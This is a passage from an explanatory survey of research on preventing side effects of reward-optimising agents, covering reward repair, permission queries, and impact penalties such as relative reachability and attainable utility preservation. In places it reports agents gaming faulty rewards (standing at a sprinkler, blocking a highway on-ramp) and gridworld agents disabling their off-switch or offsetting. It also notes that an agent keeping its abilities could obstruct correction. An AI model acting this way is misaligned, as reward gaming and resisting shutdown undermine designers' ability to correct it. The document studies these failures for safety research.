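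Caution can also lose reward. If the unfamiliar squares are worth +10 each, the detour gives up a route worth 12 for one worth −12. The method avoids unexpected gold just as it avoids lava, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest using the uncertainty to decide when to ask the designer. The posterior is also hard to compute, because Z requires solving a planning problem for every reward the designer might have written. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues approximated it, either with a sample of rewards or by treating the stated reward as a set of demonstrations of good behaviour in the training environment.

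The assumption about designers can also be questioned. The formula treats a designer's errors as random, but most of the experts whom Booth and colleagues studied shared a misleading habit of ranking states by how good they seemed. The assumption fits better when the designer has tested and revised the reward, because they have watched the behaviour in training and accepted it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left systematic errors and tests with human designers to later work.

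### Repairing a reward by comparing runs

Inverse reward design draws its conclusions from a single reward, after which the designer says nothing more. Preference-Based Reward Repair, the method of Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, keeps collecting judgements and uses them to fit the correction g. It works in a loop:

1. Train a policy on the stated reward.
2. Record some runs of this policy and the same number of runs of a reference policy.
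3. Ask an evaluator to compare every run of the trained policy with every run of the reference policy.
4. Fit g to all the comparisons collected so far.
5. Train a new policy on the stated reward plus g, and return to step 2.

A policy trained on a faulty reward learns to make the moves that the reward overvalues. An evaluator who compares its runs with acceptable ones will therefore focus on the faults that matter, which random comparisons might take a long time to reveal.

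The fitting step minimises a loss with three parts:

misfit + λ₁ × agreement + λ₂ × preferred

Misfit measures how badly the corrected reward predicts the evaluator's choices. The other two parts penalize large corrections. Agreement averages g(A)² + g(B)² over the correctly ranked pairs, where g(A) and g(B) are the total corrections over runs A and B. Preferred averages g² for the winning run over the wrongly ranked pairs. In the experiments, both λs were 10 divided by the number of correctly ranked pairs, so they shrank as those pairs accumulated.

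The room with the vase shows why it matters that corrections mostly lower rewards. Suppose the reference policy takes a roundabout 20-step route that damages nothing and has a stated return of 0. The first trained policy breaks the vase and scores 10. The evaluator prefers the reference run, and because the loss keeps g near zero on that run, the correction has to push the vase route below 0. The next policy takes the rug route, which still scores 6, and another round of comparisons pushes that below 0 too. The clean 17-step route now has the highest score, 3, and the robot takes it, although that route was not in any of the evaluator's comparisons.

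If the loss measured only misfit, raising the reference run by 6 and lowering the vase run by 6 would fit equally well. The reference route would then score 6 and beat the clean route's 3. After one more correction for the rug, the robot would settle on the 20-step detour and have no incentive to try anything better. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues saw this happen in one of their tests when they removed the two extra parts of the loss. The trained policy copied the moves of a mediocre reference policy and stopped exploring.

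The method can also stop too early. Suppose the stated reward wrongly penalizes the policy by 10 for using a side door that the designer would be happy for it to use. The policy never goes through the door, so no comparison includes it, and g stays at zero there. Once the trained policy reliably beats the reference policy, the evaluator's choices agree with the stated reward and the corrections stop.

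Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues prove that once retraining no longer changes the policy, that policy does at least as well as the reference policy. The proof assumes an evaluator who makes no errors, compares every possible pair, and judges a run by how far its moves fall short of the best available. A variant that also compares the policies it is most uncertain about has a stronger guarantee, which limits its total shortfall from the best policy. This guarantee holds only when returns depend linearly on known features. The main experiments left the variant out because it is intractable with neural-network rewards.

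### Four rewards with known faults

The tests ran in four environments from a benchmark that Pan and colleagues used in 2022 to study stronger agents. Each environment has a true reward that is never given directly to the method.

| Task | Stated reward | What the trained system does | Reference policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic lockdowns | Omits the political cost of restrictions | Keeps restrictions tight even when infections are low | Imitates governments' real strategies |
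| Insulin for a diabetic patient | Puts the cost of treatment first | Saves money at the expense of the patient's health | Imitates a few runs of a standard controller |
| Merging onto a highway | Average speed of all vehicles | Blocks the on-ramp so that highway traffic stays fast | Imitates a few runs of a model of human driving |
| Watering tomatoes | Also pays for standing at a sprinkler, where the tomatoes look watered | Goes to the sprinkler and stays there | Waters only some of the tomatoes |

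Of the four rewards, only the pandemic reward simply leaves out a side effect. The insulin reward prioritizes the wrong goal, the highway reward measures speed when the designer cares about commuting time, and the tomato reward relies on a false reading. Success on all four suggests that the method can repair several kinds of fault, but provides less evidence about omitted side effects in particular.

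Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues compared their method with several others. One trained a policy on the stated reward but penalised it for departing from the reference policy, and they used the true reward to choose the best form of that penalty. Two learned a whole reward from comparisons, one with such a penalty and one without. Two more learned a correction without the new loss or the new choice of comparisons.

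After two rounds, reward repair did substantially better than all of these alternatives in every environment except the highway, where it matched learning a reward from scratch. It also ended up better than its reference policy in all four environments. The first results came from three runs per method. With six more runs for each method that learned from comparisons, reward repair had a statistically significant lead over each of them at some stage in three environments, and none of them significantly beat it after the first round.

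Learning from scratch failed in the tomato task. After 1,800 comparisons, the learned reward gave the robot credit whenever it stood on a tomato square, because runs that visited more of those squares had always won. The true reward gives credit only for the first visit to each tomato, but the comparisons hadn't shown that only new visits counted. The robot therefore stayed at one tomato, and the others went dry.

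Repair makes sense only if the stated reward is informative. When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues replaced it with a randomly initialised network, the method didn't reach good performance in the tomato task, and they recommend learning from scratch in such cases. The reference policy matters much less. A randomly initialised one worked nearly as well, because it only provides a contrast. The method could also repair rewards that were too low in places, though this took more comparisons in the tomato task.

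A simulated evaluator made all these comparisons. Each round used 361 comparisons in the tomato and highway tasks, 1,521 in the insulin task and 6,241 in the pandemic task. At a minute per comparison, one pandemic round would take a person more than 100 hours, although the pairs come from only 158 different runs. Real people also make more mistakes than the simulated evaluator. In the tomato task, performance fell when the evaluator became noisy enough that its accuracy dropped to 75% on a pair it had judged correctly 90% of the time.

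A repaired reward should also work for policies other than the one it was fitted with. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues trained new policies from different random starting points in the pandemic, insulin and highway tasks, and these came close to the best possible performance. Longer training gave the same or better results in the pandemic and highway tasks, but in the insulin task, training well beyond the length used during the repair eventually worsened the patient's outcomes. The researchers advise training the final policy for about as long as the policies in the repair loop, which limits how widely the repair can be used.

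### Corrections learned from the robot's own runs

*Residual Reward Models* (Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues, 2025) uses the same equation, a known reward plus a learned correction, but mainly to help robots learn tasks from fewer human judgements. The known reward can be a formula written by hand, a program written by a language model, or a reward learned from demonstrations. The evaluator compares short clips from the robot's own training, without a reference policy. The correction network also receives the known reward as an input, and its output at each step stays between −1 and 1.

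In two simulated robot-arm tasks, policies trained on the starting reward alone succeeded at most 60% of the time, while policies trained on the combined reward reached 100%. The combined reward still led to 100% success when Cao and colleagues reversed the sign of the starting reward. They think this is because the network takes the value of the starting reward as input and learns that low values go with preferred behaviour.

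The starting reward also helped when some judgements were wrong. On a button-pressing task with 10% of the judgements reversed, a method that learned the whole reward from comparisons succeeded 16% of the time, while one that added a correction to a handwritten reward succeeded 98.8% of the time. With 15% reversed, the success rates were 2.3% and 46%.

Yet the same approach did badly when Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried it on the reward-hacking benchmark. In the tomato task, the first policy passed three tomatoes on its way to the sprinkler. The evaluator compared the policy's runs with one another and preferred those that watered more of the three. The correction therefore raised the reward for that corner of the map, later policies spent even more time there, and no run ever reached the tomatoes at the other end.

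Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that the approach succeeds in robotics because the starting rewards there already lead to progress on the task. The reversed-reward result suggests that this is not the whole explanation, since a robot trained on that reward alone learned nothing useful. The kind of task probably matters too. Robot-arm training may produce clips varied enough for comparisons to point towards the goal, whereas a sprinkler that gives reward on every step keeps the robot in one place. The two tests also used different learning algorithms, so comparing them doesn't isolate the cause.

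Cao and colleagues used human evaluators in one experiment. Five volunteers made a total of 400 comparisons for a window-opening task, and the robot learned faster and succeeded more often than one that learned the whole reward from comparisons. The interface displayed each clip's total reward above it as a rough guide, so this is a weaker test of unaided judgement. In another experiment, which took its labels from the true task reward, they transferred policies from simulation to a physical robot arm. After 800,000 training steps, the policies with a correction picked up a block and carried it to a goal in 95% of attempts, while the comparison method never succeeded.

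In all of these tasks, the starting reward left out part of the main goal. One reward, for instance, covered the distance from the hand to the object but not where the object should go. Success meant opening the window or moving the block. The results are therefore good evidence that a correction can fill in the rest of a task, but they provide little evidence on whether it can prevent side effects.

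### A limit on what the main task may lose

Adding a correction to the main reward requires both to share a unit, but a designer may not know how many seconds a clean rug is worth. Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2022), in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World*, have the robot learn a separate penalty for side effects from feedback. The user states how much return on the main task the robot may give up, called the slack, and the robot reduces the penalty as far as the slack allows. Roy and colleagues did the reverse, fixing an acceptable level for each side effect and then maximising the main reward.

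They also show how to find the smallest slack that avoids all known side effects. The robot computes its best return with every action available, computes it again with every harmful action disabled, and takes the difference. In the room with the vase this is 10 − 3 = 7. A robot with a slack of 7 can take the clean route. With a slack of 4 it can take only the vase route or the rug route, and it chooses the rug route because the damage is 8 instead of 15. If no harmless route exists, the calculation has no finite answer and the user has to choose the slack.

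One weakness of this arrangement is that the robot will use all the slack for even a tiny reduction in harm. A user who would accept a 7-step delay to save a vase may not want the same delay to save a speck of dust.

Saisubramanian and colleagues tested several kinds of feedback in two small grid worlds. In one, a robot pushes a box and may dirty a rug. In the other, a car may splash pedestrians if it drives fast through puddles. The feedback came from an oracle, which stands in for a person who knows the right answer.

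Corrections needed the fewest samples. The oracle watched the robot, stopped it at an unacceptable action and named a better one. Corrections would demand the most attention from a real person, though, who would have to watch the robot the whole time. Five hundred answers to questions about randomly chosen actions were enough to greatly reduce harm. Demonstrations were less reliable because they gave no information about places the demonstrator never visited.

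The method only covers side effects whose harm appears immediately after the action that causes it, happens every time, and is mild enough for the robot to learn about it while it works. It would work for dirtying a rug, but not for harm that builds up over many steps that each look harmless.

### Asking for permission

Feedback of this kind usually comes after the robot has acted or proposed a particular action, but the robot can also ask in advance which parts of the world it may change. Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2018), in *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality*, give the example of a robot told to turn off a switch, with doors, boxes and a carpet in the way. They argue that a trustworthy robot should change only the features its user has explicitly permitted it to change. The robot therefore plans as if every unmentioned feature were off limits, and asks about the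 ones that could make a difference.

The robot can't ask about everything, so it uses minimax regret, choosing the question whose largest possible regret is smallest. Regret is the return the robot loses by asking one question when another would have turned out better.

In the room with the vase, the robot already has a permitted route worth 3. Permission to break the vase would open a route worth 10, and permission to soil the rug would open one worth 6. If the robot asks only about the vase, the worst outcome is that it is refused when soiling the rug would have been allowed, and it loses 3. If it asks only about the rug, the worst outcome is that it is refused when breaking the vase would have been allowed, and it loses 7. The robot should therefore ask about the vase, because the most it could lose is smaller.

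*On Querying for Safe Optimality in Factored Markov Decision Processes*, a short paper from the same year, reports that its algorithm finds questions much faster than a more exhaustive search, and that the questions are better than those from the best known heuristic. The later *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints* deals with robots that have no permitted way to do the task. It looks for the fewest questions needed to either find a safe policy or prove that none exists.

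Answering these questions is easier for the designer than setting weights because each answer is only yes or no. But the designer can't express a tradeoff this way, such as accepting a broken vase in the vase room to save 16 steps but not to save 5. The approach also errs towards doing less. Saisubramanian and colleagues point out that a robot will stop if every route is forbidden, even if its user would rather have a dirty rug than an unfinished job.

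### Reading preferences from the room itself

People may also give evidence of their preferences unintentionally. Shah and Krasheninnikov (2019), in *Learning preferences by looking at the world*, observe that household chores are a few specific changes people want in their house, and that most other changes would be unwelcome. People forget to mention the changes they don't want because the house is already as they like it in those respects. In *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) note that when people have been acting in a place for some time, its present state reflects what they want, so a robot can infer preferences from it before acting.

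Suppose a vase is still standing in the middle of a room that people have crossed ten times. If they didn't care about the vase and each crossing had a one-in-three chance of knocking it over, it would have survived all ten less than 2% of the time. If they did care, they would have walked around it. A robot that initially considered both possibilities equally likely should now be about 98% sure that they care. Amodei and colleagues had used the same observation to argue that side effects tend to be bad on average, but a robot can also use it to infer which features people have been protecting.

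The intact vase doesn't show how much people care about it, since any preference strong enough to make them walk around it would have the same result. The robot can also learn only about dangers that people themselves create. If nobody has ever pushed a heavy box across the rug, a clean rug doesn't show that anyone would mind the marks. The robot also needs a model of how people's actions change the room, because it learns nothing from an upright vase if it doesn't know that people can knock vases over.

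### Features that the system does not have

All of these methods require a system that can represent what people care about. Saisubramanian and colleagues tested this by removing the relevant features from the robot's description of its surroundings. The box-pushing robot could register whether it was pushing the box but not what kind of floor it was on. The same action was then penalized on the rug but not elsewhere, so the feedback seemed contradictory. The robot could no longer learn the penalty properly and became worse at avoiding the damage. The car that couldn't detect puddles or pedestrians had the same problem.

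Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, analyses a robot that learns a person's preferences from their orders. To improve on the person's own decisions, the robot must sometimes depart from those orders. If its model of preferences lacks properties that the person cares about, there remains some chance that it will choose a worse action, however many orders it observes.

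Inverse reward design is affected in a similar way, because its prior has to give some probability to a reward close to the true one. In the lava tests, the 50 numbers per square still distinguished lava from grass, even though Alice had never named lava. If a robot recorded only the colour of each square, and the reward had to be a weighted sum of red, green and blue, probably no set of weights would express what she wanted. The poorer results with the classifier support this, since its three labels did not preserve the distinction that mattered.

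A neural network loosens this requirement but doesn't remove it. The correction g in reward repair can build its own features from the 312 numbers that describe the state of the simulated pandemic, so nobody has to name the missing factor. But g can't respond to anything those numbers leave out. Permission queries are stricter, because the robot can ask about the carpet only if its model contains a carpet. A factor that never varied in the data is harder to infer, because even a complete list of features doesn't determine its weight.

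### Harms that the evaluator does not see

The methods that rely on judgements also need people to notice the harm. The simulated evaluators in most of these experiments worked from the true reward, so they missed harm only through random error. Human evaluators may miss more, such as the force the care robot put on its patient's arm. Corrections have the same weakness, because the robot treats every action the observer doesn't interrupt as acceptable.

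Reward repair can turn such an oversight into apparent support for the stated reward. Suppose the camera doesn't cover the vase. The evaluator sees one run that arrives in 10 steps and another that takes 20, and prefers the shorter one. The stated reward ranks them the same way, so the loss keeps the correction near zero on both runs. The method can't distinguish a harmless run from a harmful one that looked harmless, and showing more evaluators the same video would only add to the agreement with the stated reward.

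Inverse reward design offers some protection here, because the cautious robot avoids lava without anyone having to judge a run that crosses it. This protection covers harms that were absent from training, but if a harm occurred in training and the designer didn't notice it, the method treats it as one the designer accepted.

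## One general penalty for side effects

Trial and inference both rely on people to supply what the objective lacks, by noticing a harm, answering a question or writing a careful reward. An impact penalty relies on them less because it penalizes any change the system makes to the world, so the rug gets some protection even if the designer never thought about it.

Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, explain why a crude penalty for changing the environment might work. They split the true reward into one part for the task and another for everything else in the environment. The task part is fairly easy for designers to write because they build the system for that task. The other part would have to cover anything that could go wrong, but "don't change much" roughly approximates it because people's surroundings mostly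 suit them already.

Timing is another reason for a general penalty, because correcting a factory robot's reward doesn't bring back a machine it has already wrecked. In *Conservative Agency*, Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) therefore want a system to keep its options open while its objective may still be wrong. Breaking a vase interferes with every goal that involves vases, and the designer may have intended one of those goals.

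### Task reward minus a weighted deviation

Most impact penalties have the form that Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues set out in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018):

total reward = task reward − β × d(s; b)

Here s is the state the system has just reached, b is the baseline, d measures how far s deviates from b, and β is the weight. The designer has to choose b, d and β.

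The penalty discourages irreversible changes instead of forbidding them because some tasks require them. A robot has to break eggs to make an omelette, for example, but it can cross a room without breaking a vase. With a suitable weight, the penalty outweighs the few seconds the robot saves by going through the vase, but not the large reward for the omelette.

The simplest baseline is the starting state, which works when the system is the only thing changing the world. Krakovna and colleagues built a gridworld called Sushi, in which a dish travels along a conveyor belt to a hungry customer. Once the customer eats it, nobody can restore the starting state. An agent with this baseline therefore has a reason to take the dish off the belt. The researchers call this behavior interference.

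The inaction baseline is the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing since the start. The customer eats the sushi either way, so the agent gets no penalty for it. But suppose the agent's task is to take a vase off a belt before it falls and breaks. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so the intact vase counts as a deviation from the baseline and is penalized at every later step. The agent can stop these penalties by collecting its reward and then putting the vase back on the belt, which is called offsetting.

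The stepwise inaction baseline compares each action with doing nothing for that one step. The agent is penalized once for rescuing the vase, in the same step that it earns the reward, and gains nothing by putting the vase back. But this baseline can miss delayed effects. If a robot drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is still intact one step later, and by the time it lands, the vase breaks in the baseline too. Methods that use this baseline therefore usually compare two simulated futures, one after the action and one after inaction.

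### Counting the states that remain reachable

An obvious way to measure deviation is by whether the system can still return to the baseline state. Under this measure, breaking one vase results in the same maximum penalty as breaking a hundred, so once the task has forced one irreversible change, further damage adds no penalty.

Relative reachability, the measure that Krakovna and colleagues propose, counts how many states the system has put out of reach:

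d(s; b) = (1/N) × Σₓ max(R(b; x) − R(s; x), 0)

N is the number of states. R(s; x) is the reachability of state x from s, which is γⁿ if the quickest route takes n steps and zero if there is no route. With γ = 1, every reachable state counts as 1, however far away it is. Because of the maximum with zero, the system is penalized for making states less reachable but not rewarded for making others more reachable.

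Take a robot that has to get from A to C in this grid, where a vase stands on B:

| A (robot) | B (vase) | C (goal) |
|---|---|---|
| D | E | F |

A state consists of the robot's position and the condition of the vase. The robot can stand on five squares while the vase is intact and on all six once it has broken, which makes 11 states. Set γ = 1 and suppose the robot could keep moving after it reaches C. From the start it can reach all 11 states. After it drives through B, the five states with an intact vase are gone, so

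d = 5/11 ≈ 0.45

The detour through D, E and F puts nothing out of reach, so d stays at zero. If each step reduces the reward by 1, the detour loses 2 more than the direct route. With the stepwise baseline, the robot is penalized 0.45β once, when it breaks the vase, and prefers the detour if β is above 4.4. With the inaction baseline, it is penalized 0.45β on both steps of the direct route, so it prefers the detour if β is above 2.2.

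If a second vase is placed on E, every route breaks at least one vase. This version has 20 states. Breaking one vase puts 7 of them out of reach, for a penalty of 0.35, and breaking both puts 12 out of reach, for a penalty of 0.60. The simpler measure gives a penalty of 1 in both cases, so under that measure the robot has no reason to spare the second vase.

Krakovna and colleagues tested the choices in small gridworlds. In Sushi, relative reachability led to interference with the starting-state baseline but not with either inaction baseline. In the conveyor-belt task, no penalty with the stepwise baseline led to offsetting, but most penalties with the inaction baseline did. In a third task, the agent could take the quickest route by pushing a box into a corner, where it would be stuck for good, or take a slightly longer route by pushing it aside. With every baseline, the agent took the longer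 route under relative reachability but not under the simpler measure.

The researchers tried eight weights for each penalty, from 0.1 to 300, and kept the one that scored best on the designer's true preferences. A designer who could compute that score wouldn't need an impact penalty. The results show that a good weight exists in these gridworlds, but not that a designer could find it without knowing the omitted factor. The exact calculation also compares every pair of states, which is impractical in environments much larger than a gridworld.

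### Preserving the ability to pursue random goals

Turner and colleagues replaced the list of states with a list of goals. Attainable utility preservation, their method, gives the agent a set of auxiliary reward functions and charges it for changing how well it could do on them:

penalty(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

total reward = R(s, a) − λ × penalty(s, a) / scale(s)

Qᵢ(s, a) is the best return the agent could get on auxiliary goal i after taking action a in state s, and ∅ means doing nothing. The scale is the sum of the Qᵢ(s, ∅), so the size of the penalty doesn't depend on the units of the auxiliary rewards. Suppose the best returns on three goals are 5, 4 and 1 after doing nothing, and 5, 1 and 2 after breaking a vase. The absolute differences add up to a penalty of 0 + 3 + 1 = 4, and the scale is 10, so breaking the vase reduces the agent's reward by 0.4λ.

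Because it uses an absolute value, the penalty also applies when the agent becomes more able. This helps deter the agent from disabling its off-switch. If the agent is about to be switched off, disabling the switch improves its prospects on nearly every goal, so a penalty on losses alone would not apply.

Each auxiliary goal assigned every state a random reward between 0 and 1, using no information about what the designer wanted. Turner and colleagues tested the method in five gridworlds where the agent could earn a reward of 1 and had one way to misbehave. The table shows which agents achieved the best outcome.

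| Agent | Crate stuck in corner | Bumping into a person | Disabling the off-switch | Putting a rescued vase back | Blocking a pallet on its way to a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Relative reachability, inaction baseline | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Attainable utility, starting-state baseline | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Attainable utility, inaction baseline | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
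| Attainable utility, losses only | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Attainable utility, stepwise baseline, any change | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Only the complete method passed all five tests, but Turner and colleagues expect that relative reachability with the stepwise baseline and a penalty for any change would too. The results are therefore better evidence for those two choices than for counting goals instead of states. The agents with an impact penalty had a perfect model of the gridworld and looked nine steps ahead. A version that learned without a model failed the off-switch test because it underestimated the delayed effect of disabling the switch.

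The more surprising result is that five random goals were enough to protect the crate. If the values of different goals were unrelated, the designer would need an enormous number of random goals before one happened to protect it. Turner and colleagues conclude that goals share many of their requirements, so an action that ruins one often damages others.

### SafeLife

In a gridworld with a few dozen states, an agent can learn the value of 30 random goals. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) applies the method to SafeLife, a suite of games with billions of states. SafeLife is based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on how many live neighbours they have. The agent earns reward for building patterns of grey cells or removing red ones. Green cells don't affect its reward, but the agent can easily destroy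 them, sometimes just by walking past. The side-effect score measures how much the green cells at the end of a run differ from what they would have been without the agent.

Random rewards over so many states would be too hard to learn. Turner and colleagues therefore let the agent wander for 100,000 steps and trained an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input, to reduce each view of the game to a single number, which they used as the only auxiliary goal. The agent spent a million steps learning how well it could raise this number from any position, then trained for 3.9 million steps on the task reward minus the penalty. The comparison agent used the same learning algorithm without a penalty.

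| Task | Side effects, relative to no penalty | Task reward, relative to no penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, fewer green cells | 28% | Higher |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | About the same |
| Build patterns, more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Build patterns while new cells appear at random | 39% | 111% |

Preserving the value of a single goal reduced the damage in all four tasks and lowered reward in only one, even though nobody had chosen that goal to protect green cells. The autoencoder had learned the goal from views of the game, so it wasn't random in the way the gridworld goals were. When Turner and colleagues used a plain random formula on the screen instead, side effects fell by 48% in the last task and only slightly, if at all, in the others. A single goal seems to be enough when it reflects some of the structure of the environment. Adding goals had reduced side effects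 in the gridworlds, but that pattern did not recur here with four or eight goals.

The experiments also included a much simpler penalty, applied for every cell that differed from its starting value. With this penalty, the agent protected green cells better in two of the tasks where nothing changes at random, but earned less reward. In the last task it usually earned none, because new cells kept appearing whatever it did.

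Most of these tests used the same levels for training and evaluation. Side effects tended to increase in further experiments with more levels, but the penalty still reduced them, even when every run used a new level.

### Credit for future tasks

Why should anyone mind if a system puts states out of reach? Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, answer that people may want it to do something else there afterwards. If the robot breaks the vase, nobody can later ask it to put flowers in the vase. They therefore give the agent credit for the future tasks it could still do:

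extra reward(s) = β × D(s) × Σᵢ F(i) × Vᵢ(s)

F(i) is the probability that the next task will be task i. Each task is to reach a particular state, and the value of task i, Vᵢ(s), is γⁿ if the agent is n steps from that state. D(s) is 1 when the current task ends and 1 − γ before then, because 1 − γ represents the chance that the current task ends at any given step.

On its own, this credit encourages interference. Future tasks might involve the sushi, so the agent would do better to keep it from the customer. Krakovna and colleagues define the problem exactly: an extra reward creates an incentive to interfere if, with the task reward removed, some policy earns more of it than the default policy of doing nothing. Their remedy is to imagine a second agent that has done nothing so far. Both agents then attempt the future task, and the credit depends on the slower one:

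Vᵢ = γ^max(n, n′)

where n′ is the number of steps the idle agent would need. If the customer has eaten the sushi in the idle agent's world, that agent can never deliver it, so n′ is infinite and the credit is zero. Taking the sushi then gains nothing. Krakovna and colleagues prove that this removes the incentive to interfere when actions have certain outcomes. In that case the formula also produces the same incentives as relative reachability, so the future-task argument explains why the older penalty works.

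They compared the future-task method with a reward for being able to return to the starting state. Both protected a vase that the agent could walk around. But in a game where the agent had to collect coins, collecting one already made it impossible to return to the starting state, so the agent with the simpler reward pushed every box into a position from which it couldn't be recovered. It caused two side effects per run with two boxes and three with three. The exact future-task method caused none with two boxes and ran out of memory with three. A neural-network approximation could handle both versions, but caused an average of 0.53 side effects with two boxes and 1.04 with three.

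### Other people's abilities

All these measures concern what the agent itself can do, which is a poor guide to what its actions do to others. An agent that walks off with the only key to a workshop keeps all its own options. Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, therefore add the prospects of whoever acts next. When the agent's run ends in state s, its final reward becomes

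α₁ × own reward + γ × α₂ × Σ P(V) × V(s)

Each V is a possible value function, which gives the return someone else could expect from state s, and P(V) is the probability of V. The weights α₁ and α₂, called caring coefficients, set how much the agent's own reward and other people's expected returns count.

This version rewards helping and penalizes harm. To penalize only harm, the designer can replace V(s) with the smaller of V(s) and its value at the start. Other variants count only the worst case among the possible value functions, or only the person who ends up worst off.

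Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues tested the idea in a gridworld where two agents each need the key to make a box. In one version they act at the same time, and the caring agent also receives α₂ times the other's reward as they go. With α₂ = 0, the caring agent leaves with the key and scores −24, while the other agent scores −123. Returning the key lowers the caring agent's score by 1 point and raises the other's by 90, so it returns the key when α₂ is above 1/90. Their scores are then −25 and −33. When α₂ is above 1, the caring agent also lets the other use the key first, and the two scores swap.

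A high coefficient can also make the agent intrusive. In another example, someone loses 20 points whenever anybody walks through their garden. An agent with a low coefficient takes the long way round. With a coefficient of 10, the agent loses 50 points to build a fence, which forces a third agent to take the long way too.

The method requires information about what other people want, which is much of what the designer left out. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't addressed how to obtain realistic value functions or how to compare gains between people. They also note that an agent may avoid finishing its task if finishing brings a penalty for the state it leaves behind.

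### Deriving a penalty from uncertainty

Researchers mostly arrived at these formulas by intuition. In *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022) asked whether uncertainty about its objective would be enough to lead an agent to a similar formula. In their model, the agent starts with a probability distribution over possible true objectives. It has to choose actions under this uncertainty until the designer reveals the true objective at some random time, and from then on it pursues that objective.

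They prove that the best policy trades off the return on the average of the possible objectives against how well the agent could do, on average across those objectives, once the designer speaks. Suppose breaking a vase would gain 7 points now, but there is a one-in-four chance that the designer will next ask for a task that needs the vase and is worth 40 points. The expected loss of 10 points exceeds the gain of 7, so the agent should leave the vase alone.

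If the designer has the same chance p of speaking at every step, the agent can find the best policy by maximising an ordinary reward:

average reward(s) − p/(1 − p) × [future value after inaction − future value from s]

Both future values are averages over the possible objectives. The result has the familiar form of a task reward minus a weight times a deviation from a baseline, but the weight now depends on p. It rises from 0.11 at p = 0.1 to 1 at p = 0.5, so a designer who expects to correct the system soon should give more weight to keeping its options open.

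The derivation doesn't settle the other choices. The inaction term is the same whatever the agent does, so removing it wouldn't change the best policy, and the derivation can't show that inaction is the right baseline. The formula also rewards gaining options, whereas attainable utility preservation penalizes it. And the derivation assumes that the agent's actions don't affect when the designer speaks, which excludes the danger that the agent might disable its off-switch. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that an agent seeking to preserve its own abilities could obstruct correction, and that they haven't derived any existing method as an exact solution.

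They also scored attainable utility preservation by this standard in two of the earlier gridworlds, using 1,000 randomly drawn true objectives and revealing each one after ten steps. In the crate gridworld, the agent with the penalty beat the agent without it on 78% of the objectives. In the gridworld with a person in the way, it won on only 49%, though its wins were larger on average than its losses. When the true objective was to reach the goal without the side effect, it did far better in both gridworlds.

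### When undoing an effect is the right thing to do

The stepwise baseline was meant to stop an agent from returning a rescued vase to the belt, but it also removes the reason to undo real harm. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a robot that opens the front door to go to the shop, where leaving the door open will let the wind knock over a vase. The robot is penalized for the broken vase when it opens the door, because the simulated future includes the breakage. Once it is outside, doing nothing also leads to a broken vase, so the robot gets no further penalty for leaving the door open, and closing it does not cancel the earlier penalty.

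Krakovna and colleagues therefore recommend going back to a baseline that runs from the start, where the vase is intact. The designer can then prevent the bad kind of offsetting by continuing to reward the agent for as long as the rescued vase stays safe. Lindner and colleagues object that a reward large enough to stop the agent from undoing its work may also be large enough to make it accept other harms. They add that many tasks have no final state to reward, and that an agent that keeps receiving reward after it finishes has a reason to avoid shutdown.

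Lindner and colleagues suggest separating the consequences of the task from the steps towards it. The vase's survival is the point of the rescue, so the agent should leave the vase alone. The open door is only a means to reach the shop, so the agent may close it. For tasks with a clear goal state, a diagram of causes and effects could show which effects are which. They leave other tasks as an open problem, and the designer would still have to get the diagram right.

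### When doing nothing is dangerous

Doing nothing is safe for a cleaning robot but not for a car on a highway. Krakovna and colleagues point out that on a winding road, doing nothing at almost any moment leads to a crash. A stepwise baseline then includes the crash, so the car isn't penalized for spilling coffee on its seats. A better default would be to keep following the road. Experts can write such a policy for some tasks, but it takes time, and the penalty is then no longer general.

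The simulated futures have a similar weakness. They usually assume that the agent takes one action and then stops. If a robot jumps, the simulation therefore has it land without preparing, and the penalty includes the resulting damage. Lindner and colleagues suggest simulating the agent's actual policy instead.

An agent may also end up doing nothing. In a chaotic environment, even an ordinary movement can eventually change the weather, so every action deviates greatly from inaction. A high weight on the penalty stops the agent from acting, while a low weight lets it act but may not prevent serious harm if the measure can't distinguish a hurricane from a different pattern of clouds. This problem gets worse as the agent gets better at predicting consequences.

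One way to keep chaotic changes from counting as impact is to describe the world coarsely, for example by total sales instead of each customer. But some chaotic changes are large enough to appear in any description. Another way is to compare probabilities instead of single futures. If tomorrow's weather is about equally uncertain whether or not the robot moves, moving has little impact by this measure. When Lindner and colleagues wrote, they knew of no method that did this.

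### Good side effects

An impact penalty grows with the size of a change, whether or not the change is harmful. Suppose a chemical plant can use either of two equally productive reactions. One releases 10 kilograms of toxic waste an hour and the other 30 kilograms of oxygen. A penalty on the mass released favours the toxic reaction, and no choice of penalty weight reverses that order. Lindner and colleagues add that if the plant's controller found a free way to capture carbon dioxide, the penalty would discourage it from doing so.

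The designer could respond by penalizing only losses, which lets the agent improve things without penalty. But in the off-switch tests by Krakovna and colleagues, agents with an inaction baseline disabled the switch when the penalty covered only losses and left it alone when the penalty covered any change. The designer could instead choose auxiliary goals that reflect what people value, such as clean air, so that oxygen barely counts. That would work for the chemical plant, but it brings back the original problem of knowing what to include.

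### Finding the weight

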